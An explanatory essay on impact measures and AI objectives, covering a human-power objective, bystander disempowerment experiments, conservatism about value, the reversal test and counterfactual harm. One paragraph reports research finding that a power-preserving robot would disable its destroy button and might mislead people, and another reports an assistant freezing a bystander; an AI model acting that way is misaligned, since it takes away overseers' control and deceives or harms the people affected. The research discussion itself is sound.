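Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make people's power the robot's whole objective. The robot doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, it estimates $C_g$, the discounted probability that the person would achieve it. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

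Heitzig and Potham consider $\zeta = 2$ a natural choice. With this value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Unreliable options count for less, so a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

The logarithm solves a problem with relative reachability, which adds a smaller penalty for each further vase that breaks. If a person can bring about any arrangement of $n$ vases, intact or broken, and each arrangement is a possible goal, the person has $n$ bits of power, and every breakage removes exactly 1 bit. But the measure still depends on how we describe the world. Breaking the clock with 1,440 possible times would remove about 10.5 bits. Gains also offset losses, so a robot could break an heirloom and provide a gadget with two settings, which would leave the owner's power unchanged even though the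 heirloom's value was lost.

An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), included a small experiment in which a simulated person stood behind a locked door and a robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The 2026 paper also derives some cautious behaviour. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The person's discounted chance of getting the right result is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. Asking matters most before an irreversible step, because the person can still change the order until the robot acts.

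The same objective gives the robot a reason to resist some forms of control. Heitzig and Potham model a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and find that it would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button. Its destruction would permanently end the help it gives, which counts as a loss of human power. The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave, if believing something false would help them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

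A person can also keep every option and still lose control in another sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, distinguishes what people can do from whether their lives reflect their own values. For example, an assistant might pressure someone into ranking economic needs above protecting the environment. That person could still vote, protest or donate as before, so a measure of options would show no loss.

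### When people's options conflict

Helping one person can reduce what another can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander pursues goals nearby. It measures the bystander's influence by how much information their next three actions carry about where things end up. The assistant disempowers the bystander if this influence, added up over time, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. Relative reachability can miss this loss because a place may still count as reachable even if the bystander can get there only when someone else lets them through.

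The experiment used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each set of abilities. One assistant tried to increase the user's influence, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Increases user's influence | Infers user's goal |
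|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

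The reference assistant in these tests acts at random, which makes some results hard to interpret. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves the bystander there. That counts as disempowerment because random moves would sometimes free the bystander. If the reference assistant did nothing, the same behaviour would count as harmless.

A new objective that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's influence increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference to the bystander's influence in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. There is also no obvious reason why a bystander should count exactly as much as the user.

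In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent's behavior depends on how much weight it gives a garden's owner. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the garden, whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the owner no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which protects the garden but forces the third agent to take a longer route. The agent has to compare the owner's distress with the third agent's delay, but Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have no common scale.

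In another of their examples, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average value for the others, it puts the doll near most of them. If it maximises the value for whoever is worst off, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one agent. This last rule protects what each agent already has, even when most would benefit from a change.

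Heitzig and Potham deal with conflict by giving more weight to people who have little power. The robot tries to keep the sum of $2^{-\xi I}$ over all people low, where $\xi$ sets how strongly it protects the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, it would never reduce one person from two options to one to benefit one other person who also has two, but it might do so to benefit two such people. For example, if three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Leaving one of them with a single option and giving the other two eight each lowers the sum to 1.25, so the robot prefers this. Ruling out such a trade however much 1,000 others might gain would require a $\xi$ of about 10.

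Naiff and Goel suggest avoiding such trades by counting an action's impact as the largest impact it has on anyone. People may agree more easily on how large an impact is than on what is good, since both sides in a dispute can recognise that an action would be a big change. But this gives each person something close to a veto. If one neighbour loves an old tree and forty others need the wheelchair ramp that would replace it, the impact of felling the tree is its impact on the one who loves it, and the benefit to the forty doesn't reduce that impact.

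## Why should what exists now be favoured?

Quasi-option value gives no reason to keep old papers once everyone knows what they are worth. If shredding them would make room for something slightly better, anyone who would still keep them has to defend favouring things because they already exist. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

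### Caring about a thing and caring about its value

Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and cast a slightly better one from the metal. People who care only about the amount of beauty in the world should welcome this. Cohen thinks they would be mistreating the first statue by valuing it only as a replaceable container for beauty.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) uses money as a contrast. If you and a stranger end up with each other's $10 notes, neither of you has anything to regret, because a banknote matters only for what it can buy.

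But Nebel doubts that this distinction is enough to justify Cohen's bias. Suppose you treasure a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that you treasure just as much. You care about both dresses for their own sake, but you don't obviously have more to regret than if they had been merely useful. So Cohen still has to explain why respecting a thing means keeping it.

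*Finding Oneself in the Other* (Bader, 2013), a review of Cohen's book of the same title, identifies three grounds for the bias. A thing can matter as the particular valuable thing it is, like the statue. It can matter because of its relation to somebody, like a chipped mug that belonged to your grandmother. And people should accept some things as given, instead of treating everything as material to shape. Cohen relies mostly on the first ground, which applies even to things nobody is attached to.

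Bader notes that Cohen's view also sometimes requires people to preserve a thing, not just refrain from destroying it. If rain is dripping onto a painting, Cohen's view gives a robot a reason to move the painting, whereas a penalty with the inaction baseline gives it none. Cohen makes an exception for things whose nature is to disappear, so his view doesn't require anyone to keep a bonfire burning for ever.

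### How much better must a replacement be?

The bias is not absolute. Bader expresses it as a rule that we should replace $x$ with $y$ only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

where $x$ and $y$ stand for the values of the two things and $\Delta(x)$ is the extra weight that $x$ gets because it exists. If the statue is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, the museum should keep it when the new statue would be worth 12 and melt it down when the new one would be worth 14. Cohen accepts that conservatism is "an expensive taste", because keeping the first statue means giving up a better one.

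Bader shows that the rule can protect the result of a mistake. Suppose the museum could cast either new statue. It should cast the one worth 14, but by mistake it casts the one worth 12. That statue now exists and has its own extra weight of 3, so the museum should not replace it with the one worth 14. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same drawback, since it treats whatever the agent has just done as the new point of comparison.

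The rule also protects less as replacements improve. A machine that could make statues worth 20 would be right to melt down every statue worth 10, and later every statue worth 20 if it learned to make statues worth 30. Cohen's bias would slow this process but not stop it.

Bader concludes that giving existing things extra value is the wrong way to make them irreplaceable, and that it would be more promising to say they have a status people should respect. Nebel develops an idea of this kind, partly to deal with two further problems for Cohen. The first is that pleasure is valuable for its own sake, yet nobody has a reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available. The second is that if a forgery had replaced the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, Cohen's principle would favour keeping the forgery over restoring the original, because the forgery is what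 exists.

On Nebel's view, we should preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and lasting longer would be good for it. A replacement doesn't make up for the loss, because the replacement would not have been worse off if it had never existed. Pleasure gets no protection, because people want it for the sake of whoever feels it. A pavement drawing gets some protection, because washing it away early would be bad for it, but fading when the artist expected would not be.

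The argument's weak point is its assumption that things can be good or bad for a drawing. Nebel thinks they can, but admits that others may reasonably say this is true only of people and other sentient beings. On that view, the principle would protect the museum's visitors but not its statues.

Other philosophers base the preference for existing things on people's attitudes. Samuel Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we value, and that we can't value a replacement before it exists. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) appeals to the pain of losing things that have become part of our lives. These views explain why a family's old table matters more to them than a better one in a shop. But as Nebel points out in reply to Scheffler, we also have reason to preserve patches of wilderness that nobody has ever seen.

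It may be possible to explain Cohen's examples without any bias towards existing things. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) points out that someone who only wants the best outcome can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old statue may then be worth more than the new one. An AI could apply this more easily than a special rule for existing things, but only if its measure of value included history.

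### The reversal test

People often favour the status quo for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service that the first group had.

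Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias and apply it to a safe, affordable way of making people more intelligent. Many people think that the results would be bad overall. The test has three steps:

1. Consider a change in the opposite direction, which here means making people less intelligent.
2. If that would also be bad, the present level must be better than any level slightly above or below it.
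3. People who believe this now have to explain why. If they can't, they probably favour the present level just because it is the present level.

Few points on a scale are better than both their neighbours, just as someone who stops at a random place on a hilly road will seldom be at the top of a hill.

We can often explain why the present state should be favoured. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. The United States might do better with metric units, but the cost of switching could outweigh the benefit. A change might also carry a small chance of gain and a large chance of loss, or benefit only people so different from us that we have no duty to create them. Bostrom and Ord think that none of these reasons justifies keeping human intelligence at its present level. They accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worthwhile, because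 clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height.

An impact penalty that counts gains as well as losses treats every change as bad, so its designers also need to explain why the current state of the world should be favoured. Amodei and colleagues gave as a reason that the world already reflects human preferences to some degree. That is plausible for the position of the furniture in a house, but much less so for the number of people with malaria, which people have been trying to reduce.

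### The double reversal test

To deal with explanations such as risk and the cost of switching, Bostrom and Ord add a longer version of the test. It goes as follows:

1. A poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage. Scientists can offset this exactly with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. It seems clear that people should take the therapy.
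2. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. People will then become more intelligent than they have ever been, because the therapy still works.
3. They could prevent this by adding more poison to the water. It seems absurd to do so.
4. But if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it should also be good to raise it with the therapy where there was never any poison, since the consequences are the same.

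The example separates two meanings of "status quo": keeping intelligence at its present level in the first step, and letting things take their course in the third. In impact measures, the starting-state baseline matches the first meaning and the inaction baseline matches the second. Someone who refuses both the therapy in an unpoisoned world and the extra poison can't defend both choices by appealing to the level of intelligence. The difference would have to be who causes the change, which Bostrom and Ord set aside because they consider only consequences.

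Neither test applies well to a particular statue or letter, because both tests are about quantities that can go up or down, and burning a letter has no opposite. They count against an agent that tries to hold every quantity constant, but not against one that tries to keep particular things.

### When is it rational to favour the status quo?

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that Cohen's principle can justify some of the preferences that Bostrom and Ord find suspicious. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals. Job still has reason to regret the exchange, even if the new family is as good as the old one.

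Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could similarly argue that either change might damage existing ways of life that are valuable in themselves. If people had always been more intelligent, other ways of life would exist, and the same principle would favour those. Nebel therefore accepts that this preference for what exists is a bias towards the status quo, but denies that it is irrational.

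Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may still be larger. The double reversal test suggests that in this case they are. When the poison disappears, the recovery changes people's ways of life as much as the therapy would have, yet hardly anyone would add poison to prevent it.

The principle also does not favour a status quo that has no value of its own. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Parliament would have no reason to prefer the left. Similarly, an AI reorganising a warehouse has no reason to prefer the existing arrangement if nobody cares which shelf the boxes are on and it can update every label.

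### When the present is unjust or getting worse

A preference for what exists could also protect things that ought to end. Nebel answers that Cohen's principle covers only valuable things, so it gives no reason to preserve injustice or suffering. But something valuable can depend on an injustice, as with the pyramids and slavery in ancient Egypt. Nebel believes that ending the injustice usually matters more than preserving what depends on it, although people may have reason to regret the loss. Nebel also warns that people can use the principle to rationalise preferences they hold for worse reasons.

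McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that Cohen's commitment to favouring what exists conflicts with his opposition to inequality. Cohen thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but correcting every effect of luck would leave little of the world as people find it.

It is hard to learn from people's behaviour alone which parts of the present are worth keeping. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a wife who has come to accept her husband's domination. A robot that inferred her preferences from the state of the household might conclude that she wanted things to stay as they were. Nebel answers that domination gives her reasons to reject it whatever she has learned to prefer, so somebody has to judge domination itself.

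Counting existing bad things as worse because they exist would also be a mistake. Bader asks why the bias should favour existing good things without also counting against existing bad ones, and shows that if it did both, we could keep making things worse through steps that each look like an improvement. Suppose a bad situation has a value of −10, but we count it as −13 because it exists. Replacing it with a new situation worth −12 then looks like an improvement. Once the new situation exists, we count it as −15, so we should replace it with one worth −14, and so on.

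If existing things are deteriorating, people who value them have to act. A museum with a leaking roof will lose its paintings unless somebody mends the roof. Nebel says we could describe the survival of the paintings as the status quo, even though it requires a change. An agent guided by Cohen's principle would cut into the roof to save the paintings, while an agent that only had to avoid changing what would happen without it would leave both alone.

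### Worse than before, worse than otherwise, or worse than owed

Cohen's principle is about things, but most rules about damage are about harm to people. Someone can count as harmed because they are worse off than they were before, worse off than they would otherwise have been, or worse off than they would be if others had done what they owed them. The examples below, two of them from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), show how much the choice of comparison matters.

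| Case | Worse than before | Worse than otherwise | Worse than owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them | harm | no harm | harm |
| Alice keeps her own clubs, though Bob would have liked them | no harm | harm, compared with giving them away | no harm, unless Alice had promised or sold them to Bob |
| A surgeon amputates a crushed leg to save the patient's life | harm | benefit | no harm, if the surgeon couldn't have saved the leg |

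The first case is an example of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. If we compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened, Alice is excused because Eve was waiting to do the same. This matters for an AI because some other company or machine would often have done the same damage. Comparing the outcome with what Bob was owed gives the right answer only if we include what everyone owed him, because if Alice alone had done her duty, Eve would have the clubs.

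Comparing with the past works for thefts, but by that standard the surgeon also does harm, at least to the leg. The comparison also doesn't identify who caused the loss. Richens and colleagues object that such an account can't distinguish money lost through an adviser's decisions from money lost because the market fell. The starting-state baseline can't make this distinction either.

The third comparison matches most people's judgement in all three cases, but only because it already contains that judgement. Somebody has to decide what people owe each other before anyone can use the comparison. It also gives little guidance on a forest that belongs to nobody, where Cohen's principle would still give a reason for care.

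### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the second comparison into a formula. They start with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

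To capture the difference, the formula compares what happened with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action $\bar a$. If the agent took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a,y)\}$$

where $U$ is the patient's utility and the probability is that of outcome $y^*$ under the default, given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Suppose survival counts as 1, death as 0, and the default is no treatment. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment. For the second it is 0.1, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have survived.

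Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This difference is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. The designer can make the agent averse to harm by having it maximise $U - \lambda h$, which has the same form as an impact penalty. Any $\lambda$ above 0 makes it prefer the first treatment to the second. A treatment that saved 90 per cent and killed 10 per cent would have an expected harm of 0.05, and the agent would choose it over the first treatment only if $\lambda$ were below 2.

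Ordinary caution, in the sense of disliking uncertainty, is not a substitute for an aversion to harm. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects an average return of $100, but the return is very uncertain. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that dislikes uncertainty, however strongly, never makes the trade and may cancel the investment instead. It treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. An assistant that is averse to harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

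The main theorem concerns objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as nearly all standard machine-learning objectives do. An action is needlessly harmful if another would give at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the agent's best policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent trains again under the new conditions. The proof assumes that the outcome matters to the user, so that no action is preferable regardless of its outcome. Maximising $U - \lambda h$, which subtracts weighted harm from utility, avoids the problem for any $\lambda$ above 0.

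The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. The solution also requires more knowledge than the objectives it replaces, because the agent needs a causal model of what would have happened to each person. Survival rates alone don't provide such a model. If 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent with it, the treatment may kill nobody who would have lived without it, or as many as 20 in every 100 patients.

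Richens and colleagues tested the method on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. They took giving no drug as the default. The dose with the largest average effect on symptoms was 19.3 milligrams a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Lowering the dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while losing 2 per cent of the average effect, or halve the harm while losing 0.2 per cent. This is encouraging for the prospect of useful work with little damage, although the result covers one drug in one statistical model.

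### Who chooses the default?

Richens and colleagues handle the golf clubs example by changing the default. If Alice has no duty to give Bob her clubs, the default is that she keeps them, so keeping them does no harm. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. By this measure, a bystander who doesn't treat a dying patient does no harm, but a doctor who ignores the standard treatment does. Harm therefore depends partly on what people owe each other, and not only on what would otherwise have happened.

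Cases of pre-emption also require a choice about whether to hold other people's behaviour fixed. To find that Alice harmed Bob, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed and ask what would have happened if neither of them had robbed Bob. They call the harm measured this way direct harm, while total harm includes Alice's effect on Eve.

Two cases with the same causal structure show that no single rule settles whether to use direct or total harm. In one, Alice steals \$1 of Bob's \$2, which happens to stop Eve from stealing both. The direct harm is \$1, but in total Bob is \$1 better off than if Alice had done nothing. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Most people would look at the total here and say that Alice did not harm Bob. Richens and colleagues accept that the answer depends on what the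 person asking wants to know.

In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of harm that needs no default action. As Richens and colleagues present it, an action harms someone if they end up below a default level of utility and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, we imagine a different action and may hold any other facts as they actually were. In the golf-club theft, we can hold fixed that Eve stole nothing. Bob would then still have the clubs if Alice had left them alone, so her theft counts as harm, and we don't have to choose between direct and total harm.

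Richens and colleagues argue that this freedom lets the definition count harmless actions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second marksman kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first marksman didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues also argue that the definition is too hard to compute for problems like choosing a dose, where the possible actions form a continuous range.

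The default level of utility causes a different problem. Suppose Bob has \$1, Alice steals it, and Eve gives him \$1. If the default is the \$1 that Bob began with, he doesn't end up below it, so by this definition the theft did no harm. This would be especially awkward for existing value, because burning a family's letters would count as harmless as long as a neighbour made the family as well off as before.

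Richens and colleagues' formula doesn't fully avoid this problem either. It doesn't let a cure in one patient offset a death in another, but if one action breaks a person's heirloom and also brings them an equal benefit, their utility is unchanged and the total harm is zero. The designer would have to measure the effect on the heirloom separately.

### Which losses can a useful agent justify?

These views have different implications for someone who has to change things to do any good. Suppose a robot is renovating an old school. It uses up cement and paint, removes a rotten beam that would have fallen within a week, replaces draughty windows, and has to decide whether to knock down a wall with a mural by former pupils.

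The cement and paint are like banknotes, since their value lies in using them. The loss of the beam is excusable when compared with what would otherwise have happened, because the beam was about to fall. That excuse is weaker if the robot could easily have saved the beam, or if the only threat was another robot with the same orders. New windows make up for the loss of the old ones if people valued the old ones only for keeping out the rain.

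The mural is different because, on Cohen's view, neither a slightly better mural nor paying the school would make up for its loss. The robot could still be right to knock down the wall, for example to build a fire escape that the children need. But destroying the mural would still be a loss, so the robot should first look for another place for the fire escape. A penalty that let a new mural offset the loss of the old one would give the robot no reason to look elsewhere.

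There seems to be no neutral baseline for deciding such cases. The designer has to choose a date to compare with the past, or an alternative action to compare with what would otherwise have happened. Richens and colleagues say that no single default suits every situation, and they leave the choice to whoever uses the definition. Doing nothing is a fair default for a robot that walks past the school, but not for one that has agreed to keep the building safe and has already taken down the old fire escape.
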